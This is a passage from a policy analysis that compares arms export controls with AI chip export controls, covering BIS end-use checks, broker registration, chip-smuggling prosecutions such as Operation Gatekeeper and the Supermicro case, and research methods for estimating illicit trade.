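The same officers inspect semiconductors and the firearms that the Commerce Department controls. GAO found that 26 of the 36 countries with the highest risk of firearms diversion lay outside any officer's territory. BIS covers those countries by sending agents from the United States for about two weeks at a time or by asking American diplomats for help. Some of these diplomats promote trade, so they might introduce an American manufacturer to a local gun distributor and later have to investigate that distributor. In 2023 an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun that had been legally exported to Peru under a Commerce licence.

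With so few inspectors, choosing the right shipments to check matters a great deal. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS searched for goods on their way to Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. Analysts went through millions of shipping records using manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. One analyst looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. BIS has a document that sets priorities for choosing checks, but most of the analysts interviewed did not know about it or did not use it.

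BIS rates a check "favourable" if the goods are where they should be and in proper use, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check. Of 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, whereas BIS would normally call it unverified. BIS rated only 6 per cent of its checks unfavourable, but its unfavourable and unverified ratings together make up about 20 per cent, not far below Blue Lantern's unfavourable share of 27 per cent.

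Even a favourable rating may be based on little evidence. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of them. For seven, the analysts could not find any documents, not even the officer's report of the visit. After a bad result, BIS is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list within days so that its next licence application gets closer scrutiny, but in one case this took 706 days.

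### Checks in China

In China, BIS needs the government's consent for each check. A US-China agreement also requires the check to take place within 180 days of shipment, while officers have up to five years in most other countries.

For more than two years before October 2022, Beijing allowed no end-use checks. BIS then adopted a policy that penalized Chinese companies for their government's refusal. It already kept an Unverified List, which placed extra restrictions on companies whose good faith it could not confirm. Under the new policy, if BIS could not complete a check within 60 days, it could move the company from that list to the much harsher Entity List. This gave Chinese firms a strong reason to want their government to cooperate. In the following year, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks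 Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The policy is one of the clearer successes in the history of end-use checks, and it worked because the threat to companies was credible.

BIS still checks very few exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks on nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in financial year 2024, or about one in 10,000. The export total includes ordinary goods that don't need inspection, so the share for controlled items is presumably higher. BIS also lost track of checks it had ordered. Of the 642 ordered over five years, 99 were still open at the time of the audit. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and 38 of the others had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors, partly because their software cannot send reminders.

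In February 2026, members of Congress asked Peters about delays on the Chinese side. Mangalorean reports that he said he had "not yet seen evidence" that Beijing was blocking requests for long periods, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable.

These visits would matter most for chips that BIS has licensed for China, such as the H200. They are of little use against smuggling, because a smuggled server normally leaves the United States or Taiwan with papers for another country and so never appears among the exports to China from which BIS picks its checks. An officer in Southeast Asia has a better chance of discovering that the server is missing.

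### Screening the customer

Because BIS can visit so few buyers, it expects sellers to do most of the checking. The simplest check is to compare the customer's name with the Entity List and similar lists. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July 2026 that it had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025. BIS had added more than 460 entries in each of 2022 and 2023. A list misses companies founded since it was last updated, and setting up a new company is cheap.

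In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign firm in which listed parties hold 50 per cent or more. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that the rule is based on ownership, not control. It may therefore not cover a firm whose directors all answer to a listed company if others own the shares, although a careful exporter would still ask questions. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

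The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can generally buy what its parent cannot, unless another restriction applies.

Some sellers also run what banks call know-your-customer checks. They search company registers for hidden owners, often with specialised software, and compare the customer's stated plans with its actual business. But a firm can change hands the week after delivery, and Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that such screening can find concealed ownership before a sale but cannot serve as monitoring afterwards.

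*Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes warning signs that a seller could have spotted in a recent case. Prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, a Californian company, sent advanced chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. Its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. Its export papers named freight forwarders as the final recipients, although forwarders move goods for other people. The money came from companies in China and Hong Kong that were not named in the shipping documents.

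ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. So a check can reveal that a destination was false, but by then the chips are gone and the officer can only start an investigation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried investigating a customer thoroughly once, then letting it receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment. In return, these "validated end users" keep records and accept on-site reviews. BIS first used the scheme for companies in China and in 2024 created a version for data centres abroad. Its weakness is that an approval stays in force after circumstances change. In September 2025 BIS revoked authorisations that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China receive chipmaking equipment without licences, an arrangement it now calls a loophole.

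### An armoury and a leased hall

Suppose an American inspector visits an army that has bought 5,000 rifles. The army has a base with an armoury, an officer in charge of it and a register of serial numbers. The inspector can pick 50 numbers from the delivery note and ask to see those rifles. Some will be out with soldiers, and some will be lost after a battle, but the register should account for them. If too many are missing, the US government knows which government to complain to, and that government will still exist a year later.

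Suppose instead that the buyer is a two-year-old company that has put 1,000 AI servers in a leased hall. Inspecting the hall can in one respect reveal more than inspecting an armoury, because servers need electricity to be useful and stored rifles do not. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need around 10 megawatts, plus cooling. If the hall has a two-megawatt connection, the company cannot be running them all there, whatever it has certified. Morrison Foerster therefore advises sellers to check power, cooling and floor space, which they can do before shipping.

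In most other respects the officer learns less. The company may have no identifiable owner and no history to check its explanations against. If inspectors find the hall empty, the company's directors can close the business and open another. Officers also have to be able to identify the equipment they are shown, because smugglers have staged sham inspections. Even if the servers are real and running, their users may be tenants in another country whom nobody in the building has met.

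A careful visit to either site can establish that items with particular serial numbers were there that day, but not that they will still be there a month later. The two trades differ most in follow-up. Golden Sentry's staff return every year to count the most sensitive weapons, so a missing missile should come to light within about 12 months. A BIS check concerns a single export transaction, and an officer with 150 checks a year has little time to go back. In China the 180-day limit rules out a late return in any case, so a company that keeps its servers in place for seven months can then move them without fear of a check on that shipment.

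More frequent visits would help, but BIS doesn't have the staff to make them. Avellar proposes that BIS accredit private auditors, and suggests video tours in which the auditor directs the camera, though a company could stage these or fake them with AI. Automatic checks on a chip's location could cover the time between visits. Sellers can already act through their contracts. Morrison Foerster recommends terms that let the seller audit the customer, require the customer to cooperate with end-use checks, and let the seller suspend or end the contract. Losing the contract would be expensive for a buyer that depends on the seller for software, repairs and the next generation of chips, but a shell company that has already resold the servers would lose nothing.

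## Intermediaries: arms brokers and chip resellers

An arms broker brings a buyer and a seller together, usually for a commission, and may never own the weapons or visit the country that exports them. A reseller buys goods and sells them at a profit. Both are useful in lawful trade. A ministry that buys rifles once a decade does not know which factories can deliver quickly, and a server maker in California cannot keep a sales office in every Asian country.

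Someone who wants to evade controls on arms or chips needs a middleman's help. Middlemen have contacts, perhaps an official who will sign an end-user certificate or a distributor with spare chips. They prepare the paperwork, pay the supplier before the customer pays them, and arrange transport. They also separate the seller from the user. The seller signs a contract with the middleman and ships to an address the middleman provides, so it can truthfully tell an investigator that it has never heard of the army or laboratory that receives the goods.

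### A broker's deal in West Africa

In 2000 a UN panel of experts traced 68 tons of weapons that Ukraine's state arms exporter had sold the year before. The Ukrainian government had licensed the sale based on an end-user certificate from Burkina Faso's defence ministry, which authorised a company in Gibraltar to buy the weapons and stated that they would stay in Burkina Faso. A British air-freight company arranged the flight to Ouagadougou, the capital, on a Ukrainian cargo plane. Within days, the panel found, the weapons were on their way to Liberia, which had been under a UN arms embargo since 1992. They were carried on a private jet belonging to Leonid Minin, a Ukrainian-born Israeli businessman who also had a timber company in Liberia.

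Businesses and officials in at least four countries handled the deal before the weapons reached Liberia, and most of them could produce a document that made their part look lawful.

Italian police arrested Minin near Milan in August 2000 and found many documents about his arms business. But in 2002 Italy's highest court ruled that Italian courts could not try him for arms trafficking, because the weapons had never passed through Italy. Export licensing applies in the country that goods leave. A broker who works from another country may break no law there unless that country regulates brokering.

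### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. The centrifuges are fast-spinning tubes that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 knowing the designs and many of the companies that made the parts, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme by ordering from such companies. Few of the parts were legally weapons. A centrifuge needs strong steel or aluminium tubes, magnets, bearings, vacuum pumps and frequency converters, which textile mills also use to control their motors.

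From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman with a computer company in Dubai, handled much of the money and shipping. Malaysian police questioned him and published his account in February 2004. He said he had sent two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai in the mid-1990s, and that an Iranian had brought the payment, about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases.

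Libya wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, far more than Pakistan could supply from its own surplus, so the network ordered new parts. Tahir arranged for a Malaysian engineering company, Scope, to make 14 kinds of component for a trading company in Dubai. Scope said it understood the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police concluded that it had broken no Malaysian law. In October 2003, officials acting on American and British intelligence diverted the German-owned ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later.

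Licensing officers had little chance of stopping the network's purchases. Each supplier saw an order for ordinary-looking parts from a trading company in a commercial port, and only someone who knew about all the orders could tell that they were for an enrichment plant. Intelligence agencies had penetrated the network and knew which ship to stop.

### How governments regulate brokers

American law has covered arms brokers since 1996. Part 129 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) defines brokering as action "on behalf of another" to facilitate a transfer of weapons or related services. Negotiating a contract counts as brokering, and financing, insuring or forwarding the goods can too. The rules apply to Americans anywhere in the world, to foreigners in the United States and to foreign companies that Americans own or control. They also cover foreign-made weapons, so they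 apply to an American in Geneva who arranges a sale from Ukraine to Burkina Faso.

Under Part 129, a broker must register with the State Department every year and pay a fee. It must also obtain approval for certain deals, including many that involve foreign-made weapons or American firearms, and file an annual report listing what it brokered, for whom and at what value. The rules exempt purely domestic sales and regular employees acting for their employer, and both exemptions would matter if the government copied the system for chips.

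Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty obliges parties to regulate arms brokers but does not define brokering or prescribe a method. A party may require brokers to register or get written authorisation, or it may use another measure. European Union rules are stricter. Since 2003, member states have had to license arms brokering on their territory, though keeping a register of brokers is optional.

Laws specifically on arms brokering are fairly new. A group of government experts reported to the UN in 2007 that only about 40 states had them. The treaty has presumably raised that number, but states bound by it may still lack a working law, and a broker can avoid regulation by operating from just one convenient country without such a law.

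In April 2004, two months after Khan confessed on Pakistani television, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges all states to control trafficking and brokering in items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including dual-use goods. Malaysia, which had no such law when Khan was active, passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010 that regulates brokers of listed goods. In July 2025 its trade ministry used the Act to require anyone exporting or trans-shipping advanced American AI chips, including resellers, to give 30 days' notice.

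The United States has no register of chip brokers, and nobody has to tell the government before entering the business. However, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) forbid anyone to buy, sell, store, finance or forward an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A middleman who knowingly helps to divert a server is therefore breaking the law.

### Operation Gatekeeper

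In December 2025 the American authorities announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into chip smuggling from the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, two defendants in the case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million.

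Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* gives more detail from the court papers. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive for ten years. In October 2024 the company, working from a vacant office suite, began ordering chips from a North Carolina supplier. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without a licence. He went to North Carolina to inspect the first consignment, worth $10.8 million, and described it in the shipping papers as "Computer Servers". The consignment went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

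Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the federal prosecutor, speaking at a press conference, called the company a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". In effect, Hsu's customers funded him in exchange for the use of an American address.

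Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, Covering Katy News reported, which is less than the $160 million figure suggests. The prosecutor said that agents had kept roughly $100 million more from leaving.

The rest of the case consists of allegations. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle chips. Straw buyers allegedly obtained the chips by claiming that they were American customers or had customers in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them do it in New Jersey in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

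Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, faced a separate conspiracy charge. Prosecutors allege that he recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and told them not to mention China. The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), calls these "sham inspections" intended to mislead the authorities. But the Justice Department describes the inspectors as working for a Hong Kong logistics company, so they may instead have been checking on a buyer's behalf that the falsely labelled chips were real. The Department also accuses Yuan of discussing what false story to tell officials who had detained a shipment.

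The announcement came on the same day as President Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China.

### The Supermicro case

The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper deceived their supplier, but in a larger case, prosecutors say the deception began inside the manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a March 2026 indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice-president of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) has confirmed its links to all three. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

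In the alleged scheme, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Because advanced servers were in short supply, Supermicro had to approve each allocation internally, and the defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared false documents to satisfy the compliance staff.

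According to the indictment, Company-1's purchases of servers in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion. News reports often give this total as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth was diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also allege that far more than that went to China over the two years, but they don't give a figure.

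When Supermicro's compliance team came to audit Company-1 in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking replica servers, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the second inspection by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. An inspector who compared the stickers with a delivery note would have found that they matched, and would have had to switch the machines on to discover that they did not work.

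Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea establishes his own guilt and makes it very hard to doubt that a scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw and Chang did. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang is a fugitive. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

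Other governments are also investigating. Taiwanese investigators have searched the homes of six people, and Singapore is looking into false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained of only limited cooperation from Supermicro, which the company disputes.

### Megaspeed

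Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, is a harder case because data-centre operators have a good reason to buy thousands of chips. It began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that traces illicit trade through public records, cites reports by Bloomberg and *The New York Times* that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in the region.

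The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement of 16 November 2026 in which the Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges.

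A week later, on 23 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The listing followed news that Nvidia's chief executive had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect the former executive of spying for China, an accusation Beijing rejects. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, asking whether Nvidia had been selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies".

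Nobody has proved that Megaspeed was one. The company says its business is lawful and it complies with American export controls. BIS did not have to show otherwise to list it. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. That is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

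Whether Megaspeed sent chips to China and who owns the company are separate, open questions. Because the chip rules depend on a buyer's ultimate parent, Chinese ownership could make the sales to Megaspeed unlawful even if every chip is still in a Southeast Asian data centre. C4ADS found a complicated chain of owners who "may have ties" to China, which is a reason to investigate but far from proof of Chinese ownership. If Chinese companies only rented Megaspeed's chips over a network, that was generally legal at the time.

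The listing's effect is also disputed. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS left out a footnote it has often used to make clear that a listing covers foreign-made goods based on American technology. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, doubted that the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying chips made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its rules on advanced chips already cover those chips.

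### Pathways in the public record

Prosecutors see only the schemes they manage to investigate. C4ADS instead searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and it describes three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

One reseller channel involves the ownership structure behind Megaspeed. Another runs through Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were a small part of contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies with no credentials in the trade. Most of the buyers had links to the Chinese government and the defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

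These shipments average about $270,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks, nearly 40 times as much as C4ADS found in three years of trade data. C4ADS expects its counts to be far too low because it included only chips named in the documents, which leaves out any declared as, for example, "computer parts". Its figures are good evidence that small traders supply Chinese institutions fairly openly, but they cannot show what share of the total smuggled these traders handle. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that total at several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

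### Arms brokers and chip resellers compared

Chinese law does not forbid a laboratory in Beijing to own an H100, so once smuggled chips are over the border, the buyer can install them in an ordinary data centre and advertise for more. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found notices on official military purchasing sites that named Nvidia products. An arms broker who supplies a rebel group must also hide the weapons from the local government, but one who supplies a government, as in Liberia and Libya, is in much the same position as a chip smuggler.

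No UN embargo covers AI chips, so the American government has to persuade each transit country to help enforce its controls. A reseller in Singapore who breaks American re-export rules has not necessarily broken Singaporean law, which is why the investigation there concerns false declarations. By contrast, a UN arms embargo binds every member state, so Burkina Faso had its own duty to keep weapons out of Liberia.

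Chip middlemen are usually closer to the producer than arms brokers are. An arms broker who loses access to one factory can look for surplus stock in another country's depots, but a large chip reseller needs a regular allocation from a chip designer or server maker. Megaspeed has described itself as a "premier business partner of Nvidia", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In the Supermicro case, the accused include a founder of the manufacturer. Khan's network falls between the two, since he and several associates had worked in or supplied the European centrifuge industry.

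This closeness gives chip producers power over middlemen that arms manufacturers rarely have. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it, without having to prove anything. The closeness also gives producers and their sales staff a reason to overlook warning signs, because a reseller with Chinese funding is a valuable customer.

Producers can refuse to repair smuggled servers, which should strengthen the controls, but smugglers' customers seem to get repairs elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. Libya had much more trouble with its centrifuges. The network that supplied the parts also sold it designs and training, but Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme. Chinese buyers of smuggled servers don't need such training, because Chinese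 engineers already know how to run them.

Small chip middlemen are therefore easy to replace. Hsu needed a dormant company, an empty office and someone else's money. Costello traced a procurement network of 374 organisations, though that figure includes military units, universities and state companies as well as traders. Arresting one trader in such a network probably does little more than raise prices for a while. Khan's network was much more vulnerable because it depended on a few dozen people with rare skills. It collapsed within months after governments exposed them.

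The biggest chip channels may resemble Khan's network more than Hsu's company. Moving half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks takes credit, warehouses and a manufacturer willing to allocate scarce stock. Few companies have all of these, and a new one would need time to win a manufacturer's trust. If much of the smuggling runs through such companies, closing one should do more lasting damage than arresting many small traders.

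### Would a register have caught them?

A government could make chip resellers register as arms brokers do, but copying Part 129 word for word would achieve little. The rules apply to people who act on behalf of another, whereas Hao Global bought chips in its own name and resold them. Part 129 also excludes domestic sales, such as Hao Global's purchases in North Carolina. Liaw and Chang were employees of the manufacturer, and the rules exempt regular employees acting for their employer. Sun, a Taiwanese citizen, would have had to register only if he worked in the United States or for a company under American control.

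If a broader rule had covered all resellers of advanced chips, at home and abroad, and barred producers and distributors from supplying unregistered ones, Hao Global would have had to apply for registration before placing its first order. An official who read the application would have seen a company with no trading history, almost no staff and orders worth more than $100 million. Hsu lied on his shipping papers and could have lied on the application too, but a phone call or a visit to the vacant office might have been enough to expose him. A register would have been more likely to stop this case than any of the others.

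It would have done less against Gong's alleged suppliers, some of whom claimed to be buying for American customers. A buyer who claims to be the end user does not need to register as a reseller. Company-1 allegedly told this lie with support from people inside Supermicro. To catch a false end user, somebody has to check that the servers are running where the buyer says. The dummy servers show how far smugglers will go to pass such a check.

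The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had met its chief executive, so simply registering the company would have told officials little. A register could still have helped if it had required proof of ultimate ownership before the first large order, since the government was still trying to establish who owned Megaspeed after it had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips. The rule of November 2026 attempts something similar without a register. BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also requires a licence for most sales to Singapore, so a company like Megaspeed would now have to satisfy BIS before delivery.

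Registration does more for arms control than for chip control, partly because it fills a gap in jurisdiction. Italy could not try Minin for a deal whose weapons never entered the country, and a law on brokering abroad would have let it do so. American chip controls have no such gap, at least on paper, because they apply to the chip wherever it goes. The countries where resellers work would gain most from a brokering law for chips. If Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand each required resellers to register and report their sales, they could prosecute false reports under their own laws, without waiting for an American indictment or an extradition that might never happen.

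The register would be useful only if someone read it, wherever it was kept. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stronger and consistently enforced checks on intermediaries. Annual reports would be most useful if they listed serial numbers, so that officials could compare what a producer sold to a reseller with what the reseller said it had passed on, and to whom. Khan's suppliers each saw only one harmless-looking order. A database of chip sales could show the whole pattern of orders, provided that the resellers' largest customers did not all report false end users.

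## Measuring how much gets through

Customs statistics record only what traders declare, and court records cover only people who were caught, who may be more careless than the rest. Researchers therefore have to infer the size of an illicit trade from indirect evidence such as share prices, a neighbouring country's imports or the weapons found on a battlefield.

### Share prices of weapons makers

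DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, reasoned that investors close to a weapons company may know about its illegal sales even when the public does not. They studied eight countries under UN arms embargoes between 1990 and 2005: Angola, Ethiopia, Liberia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sudan and Yugoslavia. They identified 18 sudden events during these embargoes, eight that intensified the fighting and ten, such as ceasefires, that eased it. They measured how the share prices of 153 weapons makers moved over the three days around each event, after subtracting the movement explained by the wider stock market.

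When a war escalates in an embargoed country, shares in a company that sells there illegally should rise, because it gets more orders while its honest rivals stay away, whereas shares in a company that obeys the embargo should slip, because a worse war delays the day when it can sell there again. DellaVigna and La Ferrara could not observe which companies were breaking embargoes, so they split them by the level of corruption in the country where each had its headquarters, reasoning that breaking an embargo is less risky in a corrupt country.

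On average, an escalation lowered share prices by 0.42 percentage points for companies in less corrupt countries and raised them by 0.73 points for companies in more corrupt ones. The second group's shares moved in the predicted direction in 13 of the 18 events. Repeating the calculation with share prices from up to 200 days before and after the events produced as large a gap between the groups in only one of 396 attempts. The two groups reacted alike to outbreaks of fighting in countries that were not under embargo. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that companies in corrupt countries make the kinds of weapon that any war uses up.

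The study's evidence on quantity is much weaker. DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate that a typical company in a corrupt country earned between $1 million and $3 million a year from each embargoed country, which would mean hundreds of millions for the whole industry. The estimate depends on how far an event raises demand for weapons. Nobody has measured this, so they assumed 40 per cent, with 20 per cent as an alternative.

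The method also depends on investors being right, because a company's shares will move in the same way if investors merely suspect it of breaking an embargo. It can't distinguish a direct sale from a sale to a broker who then breaks the embargo, and it can't be used on state-owned exporters, such as the Ukrainian one whose weapons reached Liberia, because they have no share price. The study also looked for individual offenders and found 23 suspicious sequences of share movements, but 14 of these involved companies in the less corrupt countries. It named nobody and proposed the method only as a way of choosing whom to investigate.

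A test based on share prices would be hard to use on Nvidia, whose lawful sales are so large that smuggling should barely affect its stock. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found stronger price reactions among small companies, so a small server maker or distributor would be a better candidate.

### Imports by the neighbours

Weapons for an embargoed country can go first to a neighboring country, which may buy them legally. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, looked for this in records of major weapons transfers from 1960 to 2018. Because a war next door might make any government buy more weapons, they compared countries bordering a state at war and under a mandatory UN or European Union embargo with countries bordering a state at war but not under an embargo. Their difference-in-differences design compares changes over time in the two groups, which removes the effect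 of lasting differences between countries and of worldwide trends.

An embargo on the country at war raised its neighbours' arms imports by about 70 per cent. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 30 to 125 per cent and the estimate is sensitive to years with no recorded imports. A single delivery after such a year counts as a very large proportional rise.

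The extra weapons may have stayed where they were delivered. A government might fear an embargoed neighbour more than it fears other neighbours at war, and arm itself, or exporters might have looked for new customers nearby. Bove and Böhmelt tested the first possibility by checking whether the neighbours of embargoed states were more likely to end up in a war with another state. They were not, though a government can be frightened without being attacked. Bove and Böhmelt also found that the same exporter tended to sell less to the embargoed state and more to its neighbours, which fits smuggling and a search for new customers equally well. A more telling finding is that the increase appeared only where the neighbour and the embargoed state were not hostile to each other. A government arming out of fear would presumably buy more when relations were bad.

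The main data cover aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and warships, some of which would be very hard to move across a border unnoticed. Data on small-arms deals gave similar results. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of smuggling and cannot estimate what share of the extra imports crossed the border.

### Weapons recovered in the field

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, starts with weapons that security forces have recovered in war zones. Its investigators photograph the weapons, then use the markings to ask manufacturers and governments where each item went. The organisation's *Typology of Diversion* (2018) covers 11,093 cases of diversion in 23 countries. The investigators could establish where the item had left authorised control in only 1,072 cases, fewer than one in ten. In the rest, old records had disappeared, markings were missing, or nobody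 answered the request.

| How the items left authorised hands | Cases | Weapons | Units of ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured in battle | 321 | 183 | 3,600 |
| Lost from state custody, cause unknown | 291 | 233 | 747 |
| Passed on with a state's backing | 236 | 115 | 119,406 |
| Poor security or record-keeping in stores | 124 | 125 | 0 |
| Lost when a state collapsed | 57 | 43 | 2,186 |

The cause is unclear in the other 43 cases. Battlefield capture is the largest category by number of cases, but it accounts for less than 2 per cent of the ammunition, while state-backed diversion accounts for 58 per cent. The figure for ammunition from badly guarded stores is zero because states usually register ammunition by production lot, so an investigator can rarely prove that a box came from a particular depot.

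Sampling affects the figures even more. Investigators can go only where it is safe enough and the authorities cooperate. More than half of the 1,072 cases come from East Africa and about a third from the Middle East, but only 13 cases come from South-East Asia. Conflict Armament Research warns that the data do not represent the risk of diversion in any region. The cases it can solve are probably also skewed towards newer, well-marked weapons from countries that reply to its enquiries.

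The tracing is still useful for identifying which controls could have helped. Only 42 cases involved an apparent breach of an end-user certificate, although investigators couldn't tell whether there had been a breach in another 150. In 113 cases, they found the items in the country that had signed for them, where its forces had probably lost them in battle or from a store. Checking the buyer's signature more carefully would not have prevented those losses. More recently, Conflict Armament Research examined weapons seized from jihadist groups in the central Sahel between 2015 and 2023 and traced at least a fifth to the state custody of eight African countries.

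Nobody can do the same for chips, because no friendly army recovers servers from Chinese data centres. The closest substitutes are remote methods. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, detected 32 banned chips through Nvidia's own monitoring software, which operators often leave open to the internet. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published weights of leading Chinese models, but that training could also have taken place in a data centre abroad, as Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*.

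### Epoch AI's estimate for chips

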